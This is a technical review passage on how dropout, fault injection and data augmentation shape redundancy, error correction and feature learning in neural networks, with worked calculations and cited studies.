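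Zlokapa and colleagues proved that a network of such neurons can carry out any computation built from N logic gates with an error probability of at most ε, provided that the noise σ and the probability that a connection fails are both below fixed critical values. The number of neurons grows in proportion to N log(N/ε), so greater reliability requires relatively few extra neurons. However, in their numerical estimate, a single NAND gate needed ten cycles, each repeated 3,000 times, to tolerate connection failure rates of about 0.7 and noise of about 1.4. Both figures are well above their estimate of 0.5 for biological neurons.

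Zlokapa and colleagues chose the encoders and decoders for these codes rather than learning them through training. Their theorem therefore shows that reliable networks of unreliable neurons exist, but not whether any training procedure would find one.

Some evidence suggests that search can find simpler error-correcting schemes. In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) evolved small networks of two-valued nodes to compute AND or XOR while each node flipped with a probability of about 0.01 at every step. They started 150 populations from random networks, and over 80 per cent of the resulting networks made fewer errors than a single node did. Most represented the two possible answers by patterns that differed in nearly every node, and a typical network returned to the right pattern within a step or two of a flip. These networks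 corrected errors using unreliable parts, although the final step before the readout was free of noise. However, two patterns that differ in every node are only a repetition code with some of the copies inverted. The networks also came from mutation and selection, which can behave very differently from gradient descent.

The same researchers later used gradient descent to train thousands of transformer language models, with up to about a billion weights, on simulated faulty hardware (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026, *Fault-tolerant foundation models*). In every pass, during and after training, they zeroed random blocks of four matrix elements. Models trained without these faults deteriorated as soon as faults appeared. Models trained with them needed more training data, but kept almost all their capacity until the fault rate exceeded the training rate. This is strong evidence that training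 with faults produces tolerance of the same kind of fault.

The kind of tolerance is less clear. If a faulty model with N weights predicts text as well as a fault-free model with η weights, then η/N is roughly the useful share of the faulty model. McCourt and colleagues found that this share fell as models grew, then rose beyond a certain size. They argue that repetition would push it towards zero, so the models must be learning more efficient codes, in which redundancy takes up a fixed fraction at any size. But they infer these codes from the loss, not from codewords found inside the models. A large model could also suffer less because each block of four matrix elements contributes less to the result, even if nothing restores the missing contribution. McCourt and colleagues only conjecture that models would become fully fault tolerant at unlimited size.

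### Error correction and the shape of the loss

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, connected error correction to learning in a way that doesn't require noise during training. They studied Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A universal machine can run any Turing machine from a written description of that machine's rules. Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread each entry in the description with some probability, independently at every use. Because these probabilities vary continuously, the separate programs become points in a continuous space, with a smooth loss function like that of a neural network.

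They use "error syndrome" to mean a record of which uses of the description went wrong, whereas in coding theory it usually means the pattern of failed checks, such as the 101 in Hamming's example. Their main theorem is about H, the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong answer. Near a correct program, H stays within constant factors of the excess loss. The theorem gives a formula for every coefficient in the Taylor series of H at a correct program, and each formula depends on the program only through counts of the syndromes that make its answer wrong.

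As a toy example of error correction, suppose the machine misreads one entry with probability w. If the program reads the entry once and any misreading makes the answer wrong, H is w². If it reads the entry three times and takes a majority vote, and the voting step itself adds no errors, the answer is wrong with probability 3w² − 2w³. The leading term of H is then 9w⁴, so the loss is much flatter near w = 0. More generally, if a program corrects every combination of up to k errors, H has no terms below order 2(k + 1).

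Flatness matters in Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over the whole space and increases it where the loss is low. After n examples, most of the remaining probability lies where H is below roughly 1/n. With 10,000 examples, that means w up to 0.01 for the unprotected program and up to about 0.06 for the protected one. The size of this region shrinks as n^−λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient, and equals 1/2 and 1/4 in these two cases. Murfet and Troiani proved that a program that corrects up to k errors has

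λ ≤ d/(2(k + 1)),

where d is the number of kinds of error that the model allows. They had to restrict which errors those are, because no program can correct a mistake in writing its final state.

This is an upper bound, and it doesn't imply that Bayesian learning favors redundant programs. Suppose the three copies sit in three separate entries, misread with probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃. The vote fails with a probability of about w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃. After 10,000 examples, this program keeps about 0.002 of the space of possible values. A program that uses only the first entry keeps 0.01, because w₂ and w₃ can then take any value. Bayesian learning therefore favors the unprotected program, and does so more strongly with more data. Using one entry repeatedly makes the loss flatter without adding parameters, but stored copies add parameters that have to be right.

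The definition also counts errors that never mattered as corrected. Murfet and Troiani's worked example is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They ran it for two steps on six short strings and found that 24 of the 30 possible kinds of error were harmless when they occurred alone. Most of these affect rules that the machine doesn't use on those strings, or symbols it writes after it has found an A. The theorem doesn't distinguish errors that are harmless for these reasons from errors that are outvoted by redundant copies. In networks, joint ablation is meant to tell the two apart.

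To apply the result to trained networks, someone would have to show that small changes to a network's weights correspond to definite errors in its computation, as misreadings do for a Turing machine. Murfet and Troiani emphasise that the geometry depends on how one introduces the errors, and they offer the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis. A proof would also have to connect Bayesian learning to SGD and relate the loss near a solution to the large change from ablating a whole unit.

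### Where the analogy stops

Dropout fits the assumption of independent errors well, since it drops each unit separately. The failures that researchers study after training often don't. Removing an attention head removes many values together, and an altered image changes units throughout a layer. Suppose our 1,000 units belong to ten blocks of 100, and each block fails as a whole with probability 0.5. On average 500 units still survive, but in 38 per cent of passes at most 400 do, which is too few for the 440-bit message. When units failed independently, that message failed less than once in 500 passes. A communications engineer could spread the message over many transmissions to even out the losses, but a network has to produce its answer in a single pass.

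How much information a layer can carry depends on the kind of error as well as the number. A layer of 1,000 two-valued units can carry 900 bits if a tenth of the values go missing, but only 531 if a tenth of them flip. The hardware that McCourt and colleagues simulated exploits this difference by detecting arithmetic errors of any size and replacing the affected products with zero, which leaves the model a much easier problem. Dropout also sets values to zero during training. An ablation that replaces an attention head's output with its output on an unrelated text is closer to a flip, because it introduces a plausible but wrong value.

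In a communication system, a separate and reliable decoder can use as much computation as it needs. Decoding the random parity code above means solving hundreds of equations, with a different set for every pattern of losses. Each unit in a network's next layer can only apply a simple function to a weighted sum, and the layer has to compute new features at the same time. A practical network may therefore fall well short of the capacity limit. CodNN shows that a neuron can sometimes compute the right answer directly from damaged inputs, without separate decoding. This is tolerance rather than correction in the strict sense, because the neuron does not restore the missing value.

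For dropout, the most important difference may be between restoring a value and tolerating its loss. In exact recovery, any wrong message is a failure, however close it is to the right one. A network can usually work with 9.8 in place of 10, and the √N improvement from averaging, which was too slow for Zlokapa and colleagues' purposes, may be enough for a classifier. Dropout training minimises an average loss over random sets of missing units, so a network can lower its loss by making errors smaller without removing them.

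## Does dropout spread a function over several units?

Dropout favors spreading a function over several units, because the output then varies less from one training pass to the next. This has been proved for simple networks. But spreading a function doesn't guarantee that the network can restore it if some units are lost, and a unit that holds a second copy of one function can't hold a different one.

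### Why equal shares lower the loss

Suppose several units in a layer all output the same value a, and a unit in the next layer adds them up with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which sum to 1. With every unit present, the total is a however the weights divide it. Now let dropout keep each unit independently with probability q = 1 − D, and divide the output of each surviving unit by q. (Rescaling during training replaces the correction that Srivastava and colleagues applied to the weights afterwards.) Each unit then outputs a/q with probability q and 0 otherwise. Its average is still a, and its variance is

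q(a/q)² − a² = a²(1 − q)/q.

The units drop out independently, so their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The variance of the total is

a² × (1 − q)/q × (w₁² + w₂² + …).

If the loss is the squared error, its average over all dropout patterns equals the squared error of the average output plus this variance. The network can therefore lower its training loss by reducing the sum of squared weights, even if its output with all units present stays the same. For n units whose weights sum to 1, the sum of squares is smallest when every weight is 1/n, where it equals 1/n. With a = 1 and q = 0.5, the variance is 1 for a single unit, 0.52 for four units with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.25 for four units with equal weights.

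The pressure to spread a function over several units depends heavily on the dropout rate. The factor (1 − q)/q is 1 at D = 0.5, but only 1/9 at D = 0.1. The pressure also weakens as the function spreads, since going from one unit to two removes half of the variance, while going from ten to twenty removes only a twentieth of the one-unit variance.

The layer stores a redundantly, since each of the four units holds the complete value. But the next layer adds together only a quarter of each unit's value, so ablating one unit after training reduces the total to 0.75a, and nothing restores it.

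In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) give two measures that make the storage half of this distinction precise. The degree of redundancy is the average number of units that can each supply a given piece of information alone. The degree of vulnerability is the average number of units that are each necessary to recover it. If three units hold exact copies of the information, redundancy is 3 and vulnerability is 0. If three units each hold a random bit and the information is the XOR of those bits, redundancy is 0 and vulnerability is 3, because no unit alone provides any of the information and all three are necessary.

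The second measure also detects redundancy that the eigenvalue test misses. For two random units and a third that outputs their product, the vulnerability is 0 and the degree of redundancy is 1.5, because each of the three units carries one bit and the layer carries two in total. Both measures describe what a layer stores, but not whether the next layer can use it after a unit is lost.

### Dropout's implicit penalty

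The calculation so far assumes that the units already share an output. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, removed this assumption for networks with one hidden layer and no non-linear functions. They assumed a squared-error loss, and inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let vᵢ be the list of weights into hidden unit i, let uᵢ be the list of weights out of it, and write ‖·‖ for the length of such a list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. The average loss under dropout is then exactly the ordinary loss plus the penalty

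(1 − q)/q × (‖u₁‖²‖v₁‖² + ‖u₂‖²‖v₂‖² + …).

The product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ measures a unit's influence and plays the role that the weight wᵢ had in the simpler calculation. Mianjy and colleagues proved that all hidden units have equal influence at every global minimum of this loss. For autoencoders that use the same weights in both layers, this also holds at every local minimum, however small the dropout rate. Their simulations with 20 and 80 hidden units agreed with the theorem, and the influences became equal sooner at higher dropout rates.

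The same theorems show that dropout makes a network compute fewer components. A linear network's function is a matrix, which we can split into separate components whose strengths are the matrix's singular values. Once n units have equal influence, the penalty becomes (1 − q)/(qn) times the square of the sum of these strengths. Keeping a weak component may therefore increase the penalty more than it reduces the error.

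Suppose a network with four hidden units is trained with q = 0.5 on a task with two components, of strengths 10 and 1. Without dropout, two units would be enough to learn both components exactly. With dropout, the loss is lowest when the network learns the first component at strength 8 and does not learn the second. All four units then compute the same function, up to scale and sign, and each contributes 2 of the 8. With 40 units, the dropout penalty is much smaller, and the network with the lowest loss learns both components, at strengths of about 9.74 and 0.74.

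So in the smaller network, dropout produces identical units, which displace the weak component. In the larger one, the units can have equal influence without being identical, because each can carry a different mixture of the two components.

Researchers describe this loss of components as a preference for low rank, but at a fixed dropout rate, dropout favors larger networks. Cavazza, Lane and colleagues (2017) showed this in *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* for the equivalent problem of writing a matrix as a product of two others. If two copies replace each unit, with all their weights multiplied by √½, each copy contributes half of the original output, so the function stays the same. Each copy also has a quarter of the original penalty, so the total penalty halves. Repeated doubling can make the penalty arbitrarily small.

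Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, doesn't change under this doubling. In this setting, the preference for copies therefore comes from dropout, not from keeping weights small in general.

*Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization* (Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues, 2017) proved that the penalty limits the number of units only if the dropout rate rises with width. If the paper's rule keeps a single unit half of the time, it keeps each of 100 units with a probability of 1/101, or about one unit on average. Nobody uses dropout this way in an ordinary network. With a fixed rate, a wider layer gives the network room for more copies.

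### When a second copy is worth a unit

How many copies of a feature a network should keep depends on what else it could do with the units. Suppose a layer has four units and could represent four useful features, two with importance 1 and two with a lower importance e. Dropout removes each unit independently with probability 1/2, and later layers can use a feature as long as at least one unit that holds it survives.

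If each unit holds a different feature, each feature survives half of the time, and the expected value of what gets through is

0.5(1 + 1 + e + e) = 1 + e.

If the layer instead holds each of the two important features in two units, a feature is lost only when both units drop out, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected value is then 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. Duplicating the features is better only if e is below 0.5.

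The threshold equals the dropout rate, D. A second copy helps only when it survives and the first one doesn't, which has probability D(1 − D), while a new feature helps whenever its unit survives, which has probability 1 − D. A second copy is therefore better when the new feature's importance is less than D times that of the stored feature. For a third copy the factor is D², for a fourth D³, and so on.

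At a dropout rate of D = 0.1, a network with no spare units should add any feature worth more than a tenth of its best one before it makes a second copy of anything. A third copy is worth only a hundredth as much as the first. At D = 0.9, even a tenth copy is worth 39 per cent as much as the first. These calculations apply the tradeoff between redundancy and capacity in coding theory to single features, and they suggest that dropout at ordinary rates produces few copies in a crowded layer. A layer with more units than useful features can hold copies without losing any of those features.

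The example assumes that later layers can recover a feature from whichever copy survives, which favors copying. If they instead add up a fixed share from each copy, a second copy reduces the damage from losing one but doesn't prevent it.

### What researchers found inside trained networks

Non-linear networks can also develop the near-copies that the linear theory predicts. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) found that with dropout, the input weights of hidden units tend to gather around a few directions. If two units have input weights (and constants) that point in the same direction, and both turn negative sums into zero, their outputs are proportional on every input. As in the example with four linear units, this copying leaves the network with fewer distinct functions than units, so Zhang and Xu regard it as a way of making the network less complex.

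Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, looked for copies by counting. They trained small networks to sort artificial patterns of 500 bits into ten classes. They counted a hidden unit as a local code if its outputs for every member of one class lay completely above, or completely below, its outputs for all the other patterns. Such a unit is enough to identify that class by itself. They trained between 220 and 310 networks at each dropout rate:

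| Dropout rate | Mean number of local codes | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8–34 |
| 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4–29 |
| 0.5 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7–41 |
| 0.7 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15–57 |
| 0.9 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0–125 |

An average of 73.8 local codes for ten classes means that some classes must have several. Gale and colleagues argued that this protects the network. At a dropout rate of 0.2, a code spread over the whole layer loses a fifth of its information in every pass, whereas a single local code is lost completely in a fifth of passes and is intact in the rest. The average loss is the same, so a single local code is no safer. If a class has two local codes, the chance of losing both falls to 4 per cent.

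The table supports the argument mainly at dropout rates that few people use. Dropout at 0.2 slightly reduced the number of local codes, and dropout at 0.5 raised the average by only two. Even without dropout, there were more local codes than classes. Gale and colleagues also found very few local codes when each class had its own output unit, as in most image classifiers. They did not remove any of the duplicates to see whether the others took over.

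Compressing a network is another way to measure its redundancy. *RED* (Yvinec, Cord and colleagues, 2021) shrinks trained networks without using any data. It first rounds the weights in each layer to a small set of common values, then merges units whose weights have become identical and adds up their outgoing weights. The merging does not change the rounded network's output. In a 56-layer image network trained without dropout, these two steps removed 58 per cent of the parameters. The full method, which also merges similar units and simplifies the image filters, removed 85 per cent without reducing accuracy.

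When Yvinec and colleagues retrained this network with dropout on its last layer, they could remove a markedly larger share of its parameters by merging identical units, though the share varied a lot between the ten runs. This fits the theory, but the difference shrank when they also merged similar units, and it vanished in the full method. Dropout may have made near-duplicate units more alike without increasing the total redundancy, most of which was present without dropout.

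Two other studies seem at first to contradict the idea that dropout spreads a function over several units. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) looked for sets of units that jointly matter to a prediction. In a network for handwritten digits, it found a much less distributed representation with fairly high dropout than with none. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated how many features small networks represent when computing the parity of selected groups of four bits. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the estimate fell steadily, by up to half, and it fell most in the narrowest networks.

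Both results make sense if "distributed" can mean either that a feature needs ten units together, so losing any one of them breaks it, or that any one of ten units can supply it, so the other nine are spare. Dropout discourages the first arrangement and encourages the second, as Srivastava and colleagues suggested with their analogy of small conspiracies. The fall in the number of features is also what we would expect from the four-unit example if the layer uses its capacity for copies. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes this explanation, but its evidence is the number of features, and dropout could also reduce that number without making the network copy the features it keeps.

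In toy models of superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. Whether dropout reduces this overlap depends on the data as well as the dropout rate. Without dropout, an autoencoder that passes five features through two hidden units, with each feature usually absent, can represent all five at equal angles to one another. With dropout on the hidden layer, it represents at most four, in opposite pairs, with each pair on its own unit. A likely reason is that a feature spread over n units escapes dropout completely only with probability qⁿ, which at D = 0.4 is 0.6 for one unit and 0.36 for two. But when the features are usually present and differ in importance, dropout can make the network represent minor features weakly, with more overlap.

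### Damage up to the training rate and beyond it

If dropout produced only enough copies to cover the units a network loses in training, the network should tolerate losing units only up to about its training dropout rate. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* by training networks with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks received the correct labels, and others received randomly shuffled labels, which they could learn only by memorising each image. The researchers then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and measured accuracy on the training images.

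All the networks lost little accuracy while the share of missing units stayed below the dropout rate. Above that rate, the networks trained with shuffled labels soon began to fail, much as the copying argument predicts. The networks trained with correct labels tolerated far more damage, and the results were similar for dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3.

Dropout does not easily explain the second result. If dropout had set the limit, the networks trained at 0.3 should have tolerated the loss of more units than those trained at 0.1. The extra tolerance seems to come from the task. Images of the same digit have much in common, so the correct output can score well above the others and stay highest despite a fairly large error. Shuffled labels have no such regularity, and a network that memorises them needs more of its capacity for details. In a separate experiment on colour photographs, Morcos and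 colleagues found that batch normalisation consistently made networks more tolerant of missing units. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's outputs using their average and spread over the current batch, so training can increase this tolerance without removing any units.

A much more detailed test on the same digits does show an effect of the dropout rate used in training. In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) varied the dropout rates in training and testing separately. Their networks had two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units. For each combination of rates, they averaged over 20 trained networks, with 100 random sets of units dropped in turn from each. They varied the number of training images from 10,000 to 60,000 to see whether more data lowered or raised the loss on new images.

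With a training rate of 0.1, more training data helped the damaged network at test rates up to about 0.6 and made it worse above that. When Pan and colleagues held the test rate at 0.7, more data hurt at training rates below about 0.25 and helped at rates between 0.25 and 0.7. At higher training rates, the networks could not learn properly and the amount of data hardly mattered.

These networks tolerated far more damage than they were trained with, and a higher dropout rate in training extended the range. The result passes the third test from the first section because the comparison varies the training noise and keeps the network's design fixed. It differs from what Morcos and colleagues found partly because loss, unlike accuracy, also reflects the network's confidence, and partly because Pan and colleagues covered a much wider range of rates. But their boundary marks the point where more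 data stops helping, and a network can lose a lot of accuracy before reaching it.

The variance formula helps to explain why a network's tolerance to dropout does not end abruptly at the training rate. If 100 units contribute equal shares to an output, and the survivors are rescaled, the output typically varies by about 3 per cent at a dropout rate of 0.1, 12 per cent at 0.6 and 30 per cent at 0.9. The rate a network can tolerate depends on how large an error in the output it can absorb without changing its answer, and easy tasks allow larger errors. Width also helps. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that random groups of units in the last hidden layer of wide networks behave like independent estimates of the same features.

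The evidence from transformers is less reassuring. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) tested 19 models in 95 configurations with dropout switched on at test time. A version of RoBERTa specialised in answering questions lost 24 percentage points of accuracy. At a dropout rate of 0.6, accuracy fell by an average of 27 points on memory tasks but only one point on reasoning tasks. The study suggests that enough pathways survive for simple common-sense inference. However, the models' accuracy was already 30 points lower on average on reasoning than on memory, so it may have had less room to fall. Without matching models trained at other dropout rates, we also can't tell how much of the tolerance came from training.

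The strongest evidence for a limit near the training rate comes from McCourt and colleagues' language models, which kept nearly all their capacity only up to the fault rate used in training. Text prediction always leaves more to learn, so a language model can use any capacity it doesn't need for protection against faults, whereas a network that recognises digits soon runs out of useful things to learn and has capacity to spare. Tolerance therefore does extend past the noise seen in training, but how far depends on the margin and spare capacity that the task leaves, and dropout doesn't guarantee either.

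### Removing whole layers

Dropout can also remove whole layers instead of single units. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total, so training can skip a layer by leaving the total unchanged. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) introduced this method in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* to make very deep networks faster to train and more accurate. They skipped later layers more often than earlier ones, up to half of the time for the last layer, and used all the layers after training.

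In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from image networks after training. Stochastic depth improved the networks' tolerance only slightly, because ordinary residual networks already coped well with losing individual layers. In an older design without skip connections, deleting a single layer reduced accuracy to about chance, so the architecture mattered far more than the training noise.

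LayerDrop applies the same idea to transformers. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) wanted a single large model from which users could extract smaller ones without further training. They skipped layers during training, mostly at a rate of 0.2, and then removed as many as half of them with limited loss of performance, so the model again tolerated a higher rate of removal than it was trained with. But they recommended a training rate of 0.5 for very small models, so matching the training rate to the intended removal still helped. They also removed layers at regular intervals, such as every second one, which is much less damaging than removing the worst possible set of layers.

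### Single points of failure

A network that tolerates the random loss of many units can still depend on a few particular ones. *BERT Busters* (2021) found this in transformer language models from the BERT family, whose training normally includes dropout. A few positions in the layer outputs take extreme values, and disabling them severely disrupted the model's performance, even though this changed less than 0.0001 per cent of its parameters. The effect appeared in all six BERT-family models tested and, to varying degrees, in four other transformers, including GPT-2.

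This doesn't contradict the tests with random damage. The extreme values occur at the same positions in layer after layer. Ordinary dropout chooses which units to remove separately in each layer, so the model is almost never trained with one position missing from every layer at once. A network can perform well on average under random damage and still fail disastrously in the worst case, which is the case that minimum distance measures.

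The linear theory suggests that dropout should even out the influence of units, which would make such extreme values less common. *Dropout and the Outliers*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared transformers across several kinds of data, architectures and training methods. Dropout reduced the extreme values on average but didn't eliminate them. The theorem that guarantees equal influence covers networks with one hidden layer of linear units. In a full transformer, dropout's tendency to spread a function over units is evidently only one of several things that shape the weights.

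## Does data augmentation produce redundant features?

Data augmentation can make a network learn several features that are each enough for the right answer. A feature here is a property of the input that helps to identify the label, such as the wheel of a car. The clearest way augmentation can do this is by sometimes hiding some of the features. Mathematicians have proved this for simple networks and idealised images. There is much weaker evidence that augmentation also gives a network spare units.

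### Invariance without redundancy

Suppose a network recognises cars only by their wheels, and a single unit detects a wheel's outline anywhere in the image. The unit still detects the wheel when the image is mirrored, recoloured, or cropped with the wheel in view, so the network gives the same answer for all these versions. This property is called invariance. But if a hedge hides the wheel, or someone deletes the unit, nothing else in the network identifies the car.

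A network can also be redundant without being invariant. If one unit detects wheels, another detects headlights, and either is enough to identify a car, the network can lose one of them and still identify the car. But both units may fail when the photograph is upside down.

Augmentation can also reduce redundancy. If training randomises the colours of every image, colour no longer helps to predict the label, so the network can learn to ignore it and then has one fewer feature to use if others fail. An augmentation that favours redundancy has to hide a feature in some training passes and leave it useful in others.

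### Why training may stop at one feature

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) sought to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks improves accuracy even when the networks have the same design and training data. Allen-Zhu and Li proposed that image data are "multi-view": most images of a car show wheels, headlights and windows, any of which is enough to identify the car, but some show only one of these.

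In their simplest example, each class has two features. Both appear in 80 per cent of images, only the first in 10 per cent, and only the second in the remaining 10 per cent. A network that learns one feature per class can classify 90 per cent of the training images. It then memorises the rest by their incidental details, so it classifies all the training images correctly but only 90 per cent of new ones.

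Two effects make the network stop after learning one feature. The first is that a unit learns faster whichever feature its random starting weights match better. In Allen-Zhu and Li's units, the slope of the activation function grows with the cube of the summed input when that sum is small. If a unit's starting weights match wheels twice as well as headlights, training pulls it towards wheels eight times as strongly. A linear unit has the same slope everywhere and would learn both features together.

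The second effect is that the gradient shrinks. In a task with two classes, let s be the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. The usual loss is log(1 + e^−s), and its slope, which scales every weight change, has size 1/(1 + e^s). This is 0.5 when s is 0, but only 0.000045 when s is 10. Once the wheel alone brings s to 10, an image that shows both features contributes almost nothing to learning the headlight.

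Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and many classes. If a small fraction μ of images show only one of the two features clearly, the trained network misclassifies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new images, because about half of the single-feature images show the feature it didn't learn. Which feature it learns depends on its starting weights, so several networks with different starting weights together learn both.

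On the same account, common augmentations don't seem to solve the problem completely. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with random crops, flips and Cutout, which masks part of each image. The networks were 81.5 per cent accurate on average, and 84.7 per cent when combined. If augmentation had made every network learn all the useful features, combining them should have helped less. But the experiment included no networks trained without augmentation, so the gain might have been larger without it.

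### What masking changes

Suppose that, of 1,000 car images, 990 show both a wheel and a headlight and ten show only a headlight. Once the wheel gives a score of 10, the slopes for the ten headlight images add up to about 5, while the slopes for the other 990 add up to less than 0.05. The network can remove most of the remaining loss by memorising those ten images. If masking hides the wheel in a quarter of the passes through the other 990, the total for all 1,000 images rises to about 129. The network would then have to memorise nearly all the images to avoid learning the headlight.

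In *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this idea for Allen-Zhu and Li's kind of data, assuming that augmentation sometimes weakens one of an image's two features. Under these assumptions, a network trained without augmentation learns one feature per class strongly and the other hardly at all, while a network trained with augmentation learns both. On new images with only one feature, the network trained without augmentation is right about half of the time, and the one trained with augmentation is right nearly always.

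The theorem assumes that augmentation hides one feature and leaves the other visible, but a random mask does this only sometimes. A small mask may hide neither feature, and a large one may hide both. When both are hidden, the network can lower its loss only by using the background.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy but did not count features. On CIFAR-100, Cutout raised the accuracy of VGG-16, an image network, from 63.7 to 66.9 per cent. Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, raised it to 67.4 per cent, though Cutout did better than Mixup in a second network. Since Mixup improved accuracy without masking anything, higher accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned a second feature because the first was missing.

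Blending images in equal parts can also make a network learn both features where ordinary training learns only one, as Chidambaram and colleagues proved in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022). In Li and colleagues' theorem, Mixup has no such benefit, but the theorem assumes that one of the two images stays dominant, so it does not cover equal blends. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar argue more generally in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) that augmentation changes the relative importance of features during training, making the network more likely to learn informative features that are hard to learn. They found a stronger effect in non-linear models, as the head start described above would suggest.

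Masking can also supply the training task, as in a masked autoencoder, which learns to predict the hidden part of an input from the visible part. According to *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026), this can favor structure that different parts of the input share, and drawing new masks reduces the number of examples needed to find it. Shared structure lets one part of an image substitute for another. The paper leaves open whether new masks change which information larger models learn.

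### Oh and Yun's proof

In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) compared ordinary training to training with Cutout and training with CutMix. Cutout replaces part of an image with zeros. CutMix instead replaces it with a patch from another image and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image occupies.

Their artificial images have at least eight patches and one of two labels. One patch holds a common, rare or extremely rare feature of the label. Another holds strong noise, and the rest hold weak noise. The network has two units, called filters, one for each label. It applies each filter to every patch, adds up that filter's results, and outputs the difference between the two totals.

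The proof for ordinary training and Cutout depends on how fast the network learns each patch. The network learns a feature at a speed proportional to the number of images that contain it. Noise differs from image to image, so the network memorises a noise patch at a speed that depends only on the patch's strength. Suppose a feature's speed equals the number of images that contain it, strong noise has a speed of 200, and weak noise has a speed of 50. The network learns a feature found in 500 images before it memorises any noise. If a feature appears in 100 images, the network memorises the strong noise in those images first, and the gradient fades before it learns the feature.

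Cutout sometimes removes the strong noise. The feature with a speed of 100 then competes only with weak noise, so the network learns it. The network still doesn't learn a feature found in 20 images, because Cutout masks fewer than half of the patches and can't remove all the weak noise.

With CutMix, by contrast, the network can't keep lowering the loss by making one score larger if a mixed image is three eighths cat and five eighths dog. A score based on a single patch would also be wrong whenever that patch came from the image with the smaller share. Oh and Yun proved that at the lowest possible loss, every patch of a training image contributes equally to the output, whether it holds a feature or noise. Training gets close enough to this minimum to learn even the extremely rare features.

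In one simulation, Oh and Yun used frequencies of 80, 15 and 5 per cent for the three types of feature. At these frequencies, the theorems would give accuracies on new images of 90 per cent for ordinary training, 97.5 per cent for Cutout and nearly 100 per cent for CutMix. The simulation didn't meet all the theorems' conditions, but each method learned the types of feature that the theorems predict.

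The proof concerns how many features a network learns across a dataset, not redundancy within an image. Each artificial image has only one proper feature of its label, so if a mask hides it in a new image, the network has no other feature to use. Cutout's advantage in the proof also comes from hiding noise, whereas in the car example it comes from hiding the wheel.

However, Oh and Yun proved that a network trained with Cutout classifies every training image correctly whichever patches are missing, up to the number that Cutout masks. This is close to an erasure code, with a worst-case guarantee like the one minimum distance gives. But when the missing patches include the feature, the network must rely on noise it has memorised, which doesn't help with new images.

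The theorems assume that features and noise are perpendicular, and that each patch has many more dimensions than there are training images. They also assume gradient descent on the whole training set, which isolates the effect of augmentation from that of SGD noise.

Oh and Yun also tested the idea on real photographs, training networks on a tenth of CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. They scored how regular each network's misclassified images were, with lower scores for harder images. The average score was 0.687 with crops and flips alone, 0.679 with Cutout added and 0.670 with CutMix added. The order fits the theory, but the differences are small, and a more accurate network would tend to fail only on harder images whatever the reason for its accuracy.

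### Hiding features after training

Cutout and CutMix began as practical methods for improving accuracy. DeVries and Taylor introduced Cutout in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017). They found that the mask's size mattered more than its shape, and that letting the mask extend beyond the edge of the image was critical. Masking only half of the images worked about as well. In both versions, the network sometimes sees an image with little or nothing missing.

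Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) reported that *CutMix* gave better accuracy than earlier augmentations on CIFAR and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Networks trained with it were also better at locating objects and more robust to corrupted images. These results are consistent with the networks using more parts of an object, but invariance to the corruption could also explain the robustness.

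A more direct test is to remove one type of feature from the images after training. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed shape, texture and colour, one or two at a time. Networks kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour. Shape and texture can therefore partly replace each other. To show that augmentation produced this redundancy, researchers would have to repeat the test on matching networks trained with and without augmentation.

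### Input noise and sensitivity

The simplest augmentation adds a small random number to each input. If the noise has mean zero and variance σ², and the loss is the squared error, the average loss rises by approximately

σ² × (the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to each input),

plus a term that involves second derivatives. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for the purposes of training a network, the penalty can be reduced to a form with first derivatives only. Training with noise therefore penalises sensitivity to the input.

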